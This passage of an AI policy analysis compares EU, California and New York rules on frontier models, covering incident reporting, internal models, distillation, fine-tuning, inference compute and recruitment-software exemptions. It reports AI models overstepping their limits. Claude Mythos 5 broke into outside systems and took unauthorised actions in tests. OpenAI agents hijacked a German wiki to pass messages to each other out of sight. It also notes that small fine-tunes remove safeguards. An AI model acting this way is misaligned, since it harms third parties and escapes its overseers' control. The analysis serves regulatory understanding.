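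Anthropic and OpenAI both briefed the European Commission before the incidents became public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters, but it is also unclear whether EU law required them to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in a note by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Stealing personal data might count as such a breach. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models.

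The duty to report also depends on release. It begins when a company puts a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never released. The article is about a separate incident that OpenAI reported, in which its agents took over a disused German website for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, but according to The Next Web it has no obvious deadline for misbehaviour without concrete damage.

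Better reporting would help other companies and regulators learn from a break-in, but a properly isolated test would have prevented it. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. SB 53 does not prescribe how to isolate a test. A company could include isolation rules in its safety framework, and a large developer would then have to follow them.

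In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Claude break-ins would fit that description even without any injury or billion-dollar loss, but the amended law would still not cover models below the compute threshold.

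Some tests need a real internet connection, so isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that testers in a separate UK AI Security Institute exercise deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model took unauthorised actions in that exercise too.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can keep its strongest model for its own staff, who might use it to design experiments or write the code that trains the next model. This work involves no listed decision, so decision-level rules do not apply unless the company also uses the model for something like hiring.

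SB 53 applies if the model is above the threshold. A large developer has to send the state regular summaries and explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. These duties address the danger more directly than those in any of the other five cases.

The public learns much less about an internal model than about a released one. The developer has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model by making it available for others to use. Sharing it with outside testers doesn't count. The summaries sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see reports about internal use. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking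 whether an assessment was sound.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the assessments either. Arnold and Llerena warn that a law that only requires a company to report what its assessments find, without saying how thorough they must be, gives the company a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. They also criticise some state laws for restricting how the results can be shared, because the federal government is better placed than a state agency to deal with national security threats.

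The EU's AI Act may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that such a model is not on the market as long as the internal processes it is used for are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a research model meets both conditions. A regulator might answer that research leading to next year's product is essential to the business, and that a model able to break into other people's systems can affect their rights.

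The possible scale of the harm is very hard to estimate. Arnold and Llerena expect that internal models will usually be more capable than public ones and will often run with fewer safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says California will have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and could then improve very quickly. The Hugging Face breach was much smaller, but it showed that a model can harm outsiders before any customer has used it.

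### Attackers with cheap open models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to now widely available hacking software, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security professionals originally built this kind of software to test their own defences. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC judged it almost certain that most groups without a powerful state's resources would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

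*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later. Three weeks earlier, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

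A decision list does not cover computer break-ins, just as it does not cover burglaries. The attackers are already committing crimes and will not comply with a requirement to complete an impact assessment.

A compute threshold could apply to the developer of the open model, but a cheap model may well fall below it, especially if it was distilled from a larger one. The European Commission could still designate such a model, and it says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. If the model is covered, its developer has to assess the risk of cyberattacks before publishing it, while the developer can still withhold it. When someone resells access to a commercial model, the developer can also act later by closing the account.

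SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also fits this kind of harm badly. If attackers used one model in 2,000 separate attacks that each did $800,000 of damage, the total would be $1.6 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold. Rules based on stakes have a similar weakness when they judge one decision at a time, because they don't add up many small harms.

The NCSC adds that none of the weaknesses behind the recent attacks are new. Repairing old software could probably prevent more of this damage than moving either threshold.

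### Is safety a property of the model?

Each threshold misses some of these cases because of how it works. A decision list covers only the decisions someone thought to include, so it misses harm from criminals, accidents by AI agents and research inside a company. A compute threshold doesn't measure how much power people give a program, so it misses a simple formula that helps decide which of millions of patients get extra care.

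The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that safety depends largely on the circumstances in which people use a model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The model that writes it has no information about where the link leads, so the only way to make the model refuse all phishing emails would be to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

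The health care program supports their argument. A hospital could have used the same cost predictions to plan its budget without anyone losing care. The predictions became harmful when health systems treated them as a measure of illness. No test of the model alone could have shown how a hospital would use the predictions.

The Claude incidents only partly support it. A closed internet connection would have stopped all four, whatever the models were like. But Anthropic later put several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was the same, so the difference must have come largely from the models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because models may behave differently outside a simulation, but the results are hard to reconcile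 with the idea that safety depends only on the surroundings.

A stronger reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that regulating uses can come too late. It works well when early mistakes are small and people can correct them. A bank that discovers a fault in its loan program can reconsider the applications it refused, and a legislature can add a new kind of decision to its list after a scandal. Such corrections cannot undo the release of a pathogen, and a developer cannot take back a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, made a similar point to Mission Local when he compared AI safety to national security, where officials plan their response before an attack. For harms like these, somebody has to examine the model before there is any use to regulate, and usually only the developer can do it.

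This is a good argument for duties on developers, but it does not show that training compute is the right way to choose which developers have them, or that early tests are enough. Anthropic did not learn from its own checks before release that Mythos 5 was capable of behaviour this serious. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models can give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so they disagree with supporters of model-level rules mainly about how much protection to expect from testing. Even an unreliable warning about a biological weapon justifies the tests, but a regulator checking a hospital program for bias would do better to compare the patients who got help with those who did not.

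## Staying under a model-level threshold: distillation, fine-tuning and inference

A compute threshold applies to the total of the operations that the law counts. Training a model from scratch on ordinary text is easy to count. But developers can also have a model learn from a stronger one, add training to a model someone else built, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. In each case, the model may be more capable than its official total suggests.

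Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat these techniques as possible ways around the law. They imagine a developer that wants a better model but would cross the threshold by training one from scratch. It instead improves its existing model by a method the law doesn't count, and gets much the same result without the legal duties. They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that the European threshold rewards companies for getting below it even if their models remain just as dangerous.

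Most developers use these techniques because small models are cheaper to run, rather than to stay under a threshold. A hospital can also keep a small model on its own computers if patients' records are not allowed to leave the building.

A regulator who sees only a model's total compute can't tell whether its developer was economizing or evading the threshold. A rule that depended on motive would need evidence such as internal emails, while a rule about which compute to count would apply equally to both kinds of developer. That seems fair, because two equally capable models are equally dangerous whatever their developers intended.

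### How a student model learns

In the usual form of distillation, a teacher model writes out answers to many questions, including its intermediate reasoning, and a student model trains to produce the same text. Lu (2025) explains in *On-Policy Distillation* that each token changes the student in proportion to how unlikely the student was to choose it, so the student learns little from tokens it was already likely to choose. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token.

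A student model trained on a teacher's answers encounters only the situations that the teacher gets into. Lu compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a beginner has to play. If the student makes an early mistake in a long calculation, its training may have included no examples of how to recover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token, so the student can learn exactly where it went wrong, whereas with ordinary reinforcement learning it might learn only that the final answer was incorrect.

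The evidence on how much ability passes from teacher to student is uneven, and much of it is old. Pistillo and Villalobos collected results from 2024 and earlier. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computation. TinyBERT, an early distilled language model, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, while DistilBERT was only 40% smaller. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude from such cases that distillation can save up to about 90% of the computation. That estimate is generous, because a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the computation only if it trains on the same amount of text, and it isn't necessarily as good as the larger model.

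Lu cites research in which student models copied their teacher's style and confidence but not always its accuracy. Yet Lu also writes that small models with stronger training often beat larger general ones in the fields they trained for. A student's poor general knowledge should therefore give a regulator little reassurance, since a model that gets historical dates wrong might still be excellent at finding flaws in software.

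### What the EU counts in distillation

Suppose the company with the 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, wants a smaller one. The new model will have 30 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens, of which the large model writes 1 trillion. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, and writing takes two:

Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

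Writing the teacher's text: 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Total: 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The student's total is about a quarter of the EU threshold, although its teacher was 3.6 times over it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the parts of the calculation as follows:

| Computation | FLOP | Part of the student's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing the teacher's text, if the text stays private | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
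| Writing the same text, if it is publicly accessible | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

Excluding the teacher's training makes the student's total far smaller, but including it would be absurd. A toy model with a few million parameters would exceed the threshold after training on a single page of the teacher's output.

The rule on private text has more effect than the example suggests, because it also counts discarded text. If the teacher wrote 12 trillion tokens and the company kept only the best trillion, generating the text would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total would be 1.14 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The company could bring the total back down by publishing the text. The Commission exempts public text because developers may be unable to tell it apart from everything else on the internet. But publishing it would give rivals an expensive set of training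 data, so few companies would do it just to avoid the duties.

A developer that trains on text written by another company's model may not know how many parameters that model uses, so it has to guess how much computation the writing took. If the model used 100 billion parameters at a time instead of 400 billion, the writing would add 0.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 0.8 × 10²⁴. The guidelines accept a provider's best judgement within their 30% margin, but an honest guess about a model whose size is secret could be wrong by far more.

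The guidelines are less clear when a company distils its own model. They treat everything a provider does after a model's large pretraining run as part of that model's life, and they cite distillation as one reason it is hard to say where a model begins and ends. If a company distilled its large model into a small one without a new pretraining run, the Commission could argue they are the same model and that the company's duties for the large one also cover the small one. The student in the example has its own large pretraining run, on 10 trillion tokens, so it would probably count as a new model.

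Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large teacher model, never releases it and sells only the student. This might not avoid EU duties for the teacher, because making the student is arguably an internal process essential to a product offered to others. The teacher would then count as being on the market, and its developer would have duties for it even though no customer could use it. In California, a developer that trains a teacher with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier developer even if it never releases the teacher. But the student is not a frontier model, so releasing it doesn't require a transparency report.

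If the student model matches the most advanced models, the Commission can still designate it. That power is the EU's main protection against distillation, and California's law has no equivalent.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original text of the RAISE Act, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was a frontier model and the student's own computation cost more than $5 million. According to the journalist Issie Lapowsky, this provision was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models by distillation.

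The clause resembled one of Pistillo and Villalobos's proposed fixes, which was to regulate every student whose teacher is over the threshold. New York's $5 million minimum avoided the problem of toy models, but it would also have excluded the student in the example, even with a large enough teacher. At half the top speed of Nvidia's H100 and $2 per chip-hour, 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million. A student would have needed roughly 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the minimum.

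A bigger gap was that the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for frontier models. A company that only distilled models, at $6 million each, would have had no duties until its seventeenth. So the clause would have reached a foreign competitor only if it was already spending heavily. It would most reliably have covered the small models that large developers distil from their own large ones.

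The definition of distillation was also narrow. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Training a student model to copy its teacher's answers plainly qualified. A developer might have argued that on-policy distillation did not, because the student trains on its own answers and the teacher only scores them. The definition would have excluded a student as large as its teacher.

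Governor Hochul's proposed rewrite removed the distillation clause. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had crossed out the original text and replaced it with language nearly identical to California's SB 53, which doesn't mention distillation. According to MultiState, the bill's sponsors saved several of their provisions in the compromise that followed, but not this one. The amendments of March 2026 put the new definition into law. Cooley lists the change among those that bring New York into line with California.

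Because the rewrite removed the original clause, a company can distil a model from the strongest system available and have no obligations under the New York law for that model, provided the student's own total stays below 10²⁶ FLOP. One of Lapowsky's sources said of the rewrite, "They just let China off the hook," which overstates what the original clause would have done, given the $100 million condition. The clause could return, since the amended text from the New York State Senate requires the state's new AI office to publish a yearly report from 2028, including any changes to the law it recommends.

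Pistillo and Villalobos offered a second fix, a threshold ten times lower for any model made by distillation, which would be 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 10²⁴ in the EU. The EU threshold would cover the student in the example, and no one would need to find out how large the teacher was. But a tenfold reduction is justified only for the largest compute saving they found. For a student that used only 60% less compute, the threshold would be four times lower than justified.

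### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

The legal difficulty with fine-tuning is deciding whose total the extra computation counts toward. In the EU, a provider that continues to train its own model adds the new computation to the old. For cases where a different company does the training, the Commission had to decide at what point that company becomes responsible for the resulting model.

Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model's abilities or risks significantly, in ways that the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It chose a proportion instead of a fixed number because training on the same additional text takes more computation on a larger model. With a fixed number, companies would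 have become responsible for minor changes to large models but not for thorough retraining of small ones.

Consider a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. One third of that is about 2.7 × 10²⁴. The results depend on how much training is added and by whom:

| Added training | If the original provider adds it | If another company adds it |
|---|---|---|
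| 0.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP (1%) | Total of 8.08 × 10²⁴, below the threshold | The company has no new duties |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (31%) | Total of 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the provider has the duties for systemic risk | The company is below one third, so normally nobody has those duties |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (50%) | Total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the provider has the duties for systemic risk | The company becomes the provider and has the duties for systemic risk |

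In the last row, the other company has used only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP itself. But under the guidelines, the computation behind existing weights counts toward any model built on them, so the company's total is also 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It must notify the Commission, as the original provider would have.

The middle row shows a gap in the rules. The finished model has crossed the threshold, but the company whose modification took it over doesn't count as its provider. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Successive modifications could go further. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the computation of the model they received, the final version would have used more than twice the original computation, though none of them had added a third. The Commission could still act if it noticed the model, because it calls one third only an "indicative criterion"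 and its underlying test is whether the modification changed the model significantly.

If a company doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace one third of that figure with one third of a legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Companies have a good reason to ask for the original figure, because in the example a company that knew it could add 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before becoming the provider, while one with no estimate could add only an eightieth as much.

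Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model without systemic risk has to document only their changes and the data they used for them. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, but it expects more to do so as companies spend more on them.

### The American sum and the 15% proposal

The three American states' laws add compute from later training to that of the original run, but their wording leaves some doubt about outsiders who do the later training. If the same example were ten times the size, with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ added, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would make the result a frontier model. If the original developer did all the training, it would clearly be a frontier developer.

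If another company did the second part, New York's definition leaves it unclear whether that company is a frontier developer. The total includes modifications that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the earlier computation counts toward the company's total. But a frontier developer is someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and this company itself used only 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Cooley advises businesses that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law applies to them.

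California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that this rule would have applied only if the original model was already covered. A developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold for coverage, then fine-tuned it past that threshold.

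They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original computation. The figure comes from a scaling law for pretraining, in which loss falls as computation rises to the power of 0.15. Random variation between training runs is about 1%, so they looked for the extra computation that would lower loss by 2%, enough to be fairly sure of a real improvement:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A model therefore needs about 14.4% more computation for a detectable gain, a figure they rounded up. They wanted to exempt the ordinary fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions or suit a particular business, which usually takes less than 1% of the original computation. They were writing about President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. The state laws that followed count all of a developer's fine-tuning.

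The 15% figure assumes that fine-tuning works like a little more pretraining. That was doubtful even when the figure was proposed, because the same paper mentions a method that greatly improved results on practical tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original computation. Reinforcement learning has since made fine-tuning even less like extra pretraining, so the states' simpler sum looks like the better choice, at least for developers who modify their own models.

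Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss model expansion, in which a developer copies a small trained model into part of a larger one and trains the rest. They found that this takes 20% to 76% less computation than training the large model from scratch. The EU's rule on inherited weights now adds the small model's computation to the total but doesn't adjust for the saving, so an expanded model with an official total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained from scratch with twice as much.

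### Small changes that remove safeguards

Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For the model in the earlier example, one third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half a million times as much. Yet fine-tuning on those 10 million tokens could change how readily the model helps with a dangerous request.

This is possible because the model already gained the relevant ability in its original training. Safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests, and a small amount of further training can weaken those refusals without teaching it any new biology or programming. *Beyond Training* finds that fine-tuning removes the protections inside a model, although controls outside it can survive. A downloaded model usually has no outside controls.

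A lower percentage would not solve this. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. If small amounts of fine-tuning made people providers, most of the new providers would be students, researchers and small businesses with harmless projects, while anyone who had deliberately removed safeguards would be unlikely to notify the Commission.

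It makes more sense to put the duty on the original provider before release. The Commission justifies the one-third rule on the grounds that the original provider can't foresee the effects of larger changes, which implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of many smaller ones. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess that risk throughout the model's life, and it can test a version with weakened safeguards before it releases the weights. But no one has that duty if the original model is below 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission hasn't designated it as having systemic risk.

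### Checking the total

All these rules depend on figures that developers supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify these figures, or to check whether a developer has avoided a threshold by distillation or fine-tuning. Training spread over many sites makes checking even harder, because each site may have a record of only part of the run.

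Cloud companies' billing records could help, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as possible today. But each company can see only its own machines, and the records don't cover data centres that developers own. They also don't show where the training text came from, so an auditor could confirm that a student model took a million chip-hours to train without learning that a much larger model had written a tenth of its training text.

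Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation would define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities instead of their training compute. She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, write the definition and update it regularly. A distilled model and its teacher would then be classified the same way if they could do the same things. The agency would still need a way to choose which of thousands of small models to test, and training compute was supposed to be the basis for that choice.

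### Computing for longer after training

A developer can get better results from an unchanged model by letting it do more work on each question, such as reasoning at greater length or trying many solutions and keeping the best one. The AI Act's compute total excludes this work because it covers only activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". The state laws exclude it too, because they count only training and modifications.

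Repeated attempts show how the gain arises. Suppose a model solves a programming problem 2% of the time, and a computer can check automatically whether a solution works. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The model's parameters haven't changed, but a user with enough computing power now has a tool that usually works. This depends on having a reliable way to check each result, such as whether software runs or an attempted break-in succeeds. A user who generated 100 plans for a laboratory experiment would have no quick way to find the good one.

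Older measurements fit this pattern. Pistillo and Villalobos report that on one mathematics test, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as using five times the training compute. On a coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference compute helped more than a hundredfold increase in training compute. They estimate that the benefit levels off at about that point in most fields, but in mathematics and coding it can continue until inference substitutes for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

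Those results predate most of today's reasoning models, which developers train to use long computation well. *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that works for longer. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is far better than the older GPT-4o at hard mathematics and coding problems, but o3 also had more reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning.

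Adding inference compute to the training total would not work. A 400-billion-parameter model performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Reasoning for a million tokens takes 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is still only one part in 45 million of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that trained the model. Adding up every customer's requests would produce a much larger number, but it would measure how much the model is used rather than how capable it is.

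Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting extra inference compute as the training compute it would replace. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP regularly used a thousand times the normal inference compute per request, and this improved its performance as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, the law would treat it as if it had been trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. They acknowledge that the conversion rate varies between tasks. At the rates for mathematics and coding, regulators would also have to monitor hundreds of much smaller models.

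More basically, the developer often doesn't decide how much inference a model will use. A customer can run a downloaded model for a minute or for a month. A company with millions of customers can seldom afford to increase inference a thousandfold for each of them, so this is an expensive way to avoid a threshold. An attacker who needs to succeed only once can afford the increase more easily.

### What rules on inference would need

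Rules on inference would have to apply to whoever runs the model. *Beyond Training* reviews twenty possible methods of monitoring, verifying and restricting a model's use, and finds that fifteen rely on technology that major companies already use commercially. This rating means that the basic technology exists, but does not necessarily mean that a regulator could rely on it. It also holds only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. None of the twenty methods is adequate against a government determined to evade them. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second reviewer checked seven of the twenty methods and gave the same rating to five.

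Identifying customers is harder for inference than for training. A large training run has one customer who rents thousands of chips for months, while a popular model receives an enormous number of small requests, many of them from other programs. A customer who wanted to avoid detection could divide the work among several accounts. Monitoring inference also intrudes much more on privacy than monitoring training, because a company would have to examine people's requests to see what they were using the model for, and these may contain medical questions or business secrets.

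The hardware used to train a model is also much easier to find than the hardware used to run it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a model was dangerous enough to need restrictions on its use, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, either to detect forbidden kinds of work or to ensure they ran only approved models. Barnett concludes that it would be far cheaper not to train such a model. He allows that very long computations might still need large data centres, which would be easier to monitor.

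New York's original RAISE Act took a more modest approach by requiring large developers to describe how they tested whether someone could make a model more dangerous by running it "with increased computational resources". Developers did not have to monitor customers or convert inference compute into equivalent training compute. The amended act does not require developers to describe this testing, so a developer could test a model's safety with a thousand reasoning tokens per question and then sell it to customers who can use a million.

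## Staying under a decision-level threshold: relabelled uses and nominal reviewers

Staying under a compute threshold requires a developer to build its model differently, but a company may be able to stay outside a decision-level rule just by describing its software differently. It can say that the software does something the law doesn't list, or that the software only prepares for a decision. It can also have an employee approve the software's results and say that the employee made the decision.

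Suppose a supermarket chain receives 1,000 applications for 20 jobs. Its software scores each CV against the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter opens the top 100 applications and invites 60 people to an interview. The chain rejects the other 900 applicants without anyone reading their applications.

The software's seller could call it a CV organiser. The supermarket could say that the software rejects nobody, because the recruiter can open any file. Both descriptions are partly true, and the supermarket may not be trying to avoid the law. At three minutes each, reading all 1,000 applications would take 50 hours, while reading the top 100 would take five.

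### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

Annex III of the AI Act lists recruitment software, including tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates. Under Article 6(3), a listed system can still escape the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions. The idea behind all four is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission published draft guidelines on these conditions on 19 May 2026, with many examples from recruitment:

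| Condition | Tool that qualifies | Change that would lose the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen | It chooses the qualifications itself |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in a finished assessment | It proposes a substantially different result |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring | It evaluates the individual recruiters |
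| It performs a preparatory task | Puts information from CVs into a searchable database | It scores how well each applicant fits the job |

The supermarket's tool meets none of these conditions. Scoring and ranking go beyond a narrow procedural task because they involve judging which applicants are better. The recruiter has not completed any assessment that the tool could improve or compare with earlier ones. The tool's work is not "preparatory" either, even though it comes before the recruiter's, because the draft limits that condition to general input, such as a reference to the relevant law. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify.

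Even if the tool met a condition, it would still be high-risk because it profiles people, and Article 6(3) never exempts a system that does. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. The profiling rule is the Act's strongest barrier to relabelling, because a seller can argue about whether a ranking is preparatory but can hardly deny that it evaluates the applicants.

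The boundary is less clear for simpler tools. A searchable database of CVs is exempt, while a tool that searches databases and produces a shortlist is high-risk. If a recruiter's search for "forklift licence" returns 300 CVs, the database has to show them in some order. Sorting them by date would be harmless, but sorting by "relevance" would come close to ranking the applicants, and a seller could add that feature in a routine update. The draft is also inconsistent about why the CV database is exempt, since it describes the database as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks.

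The Commission wants companies to read all four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, points out that the draft seems to leave no general exemption for low-risk systems that meet none of the conditions. A provider whose system does meet one doesn't have to show separately that the system is safe, even if some risk remains.

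### Uses outside the list

A seller could try to avoid the Annex III list instead of relying on an exemption. The draft leaves out several products that resemble the supermarket's tool. Software that ranks vacancies for a job seeker is not covered as long as only the job seeker sees the results. Software that suggests changes to a CV, or that advertises the supermarket as a pleasant place to work without mentioning a vacancy, is not covered either.

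These distinctions mostly make sense. An applicant can ignore bad advice from their own software but not an employer's ranking. But the classification also depends heavily on who uses the product. If the seller of the job seeker's tool began passing its match scores to employers, the same calculation would become high-risk.

The supermarket might also hire self-employed drivers and call the process procurement. Software that compares suppliers' bids is not high-risk merely because some of the bidders are individuals. But the European Commission adds that this exclusion does not apply if the software in effect selects or evaluates the person instead of the proposal. That could happen here if every driver charges the same rate, because the proposals would then differ mainly in who the driver is.

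### Who makes the assessment

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for an exemption. Before selling the system, the provider must write down its intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition for exemption it meets and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor the employer has any of the duties for high-risk systems.

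This lets the company with the most to gain from an exemption make the first decision. National authorities can ask for the assessment, examine the system themselves, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The draft encourages employers to check the database before they buy, where the supermarket would at least see that the seller had claimed an exemption.

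The European Commission had wanted to end the registration of exempt systems, but the Council and Parliament both restored the requirement, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus, keeps the registration but removes two items that the original Act required: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and a list of the countries where it is available.

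The summary is short, but losing it matters because entries will no longer have to explain how a system meets the condition they name, such as "preparatory task". A researcher or trade union that found a ranking tool in the database would see the label but not the argument for it. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but they first need a reason to single out that system.

The rules for Annex III do not apply yet, so nobody has tested these exemptions in an enforcement case. The draft guidelines are not binding. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

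### Disclaimers, modules and agents

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the draft, a provider can't avoid classification by forbidding customers to assess job applicants in its terms of service if its website shows a recruiter looking at a list of "top candidates". It has to exclude the use clearly and consistently in all its materials.

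The same principle applies to general-purpose systems such as chatbots. If a provider presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. DLA Piper (2026) describes this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may be difficult to rebut. Many providers mention recruitment, a high-risk use, in their advertising.

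This closes an obvious gap, but it may cover too much. A company that sells a writing assistant to every kind of office would have to either comply with the high-risk rules or list the uses it forbids. Most such companies would probably choose the list. Responsibility could then move to any employer that ignored the list and used the assistant to rank applicants.

A seller could also divide the supermarket's tool into three products. One would extract facts from CVs, another would compare those facts with the job description, and the last would sort the results for display. The first might well be exempt on its own. But the draft treats the three as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, and it does the same for AI agents that work together. An agent that only collects CVs can therefore lose its exemption because another agent uses them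 to choose candidates.

The law firm Gowling WLG concludes that breaking a system into modules will not avoid the classification. That conclusion is clearest when one company sells all the modules. If the supermarket bought them from three companies and connected them itself, it may be that none of the sellers intended to offer a ranking tool. The supermarket could then become the provider.

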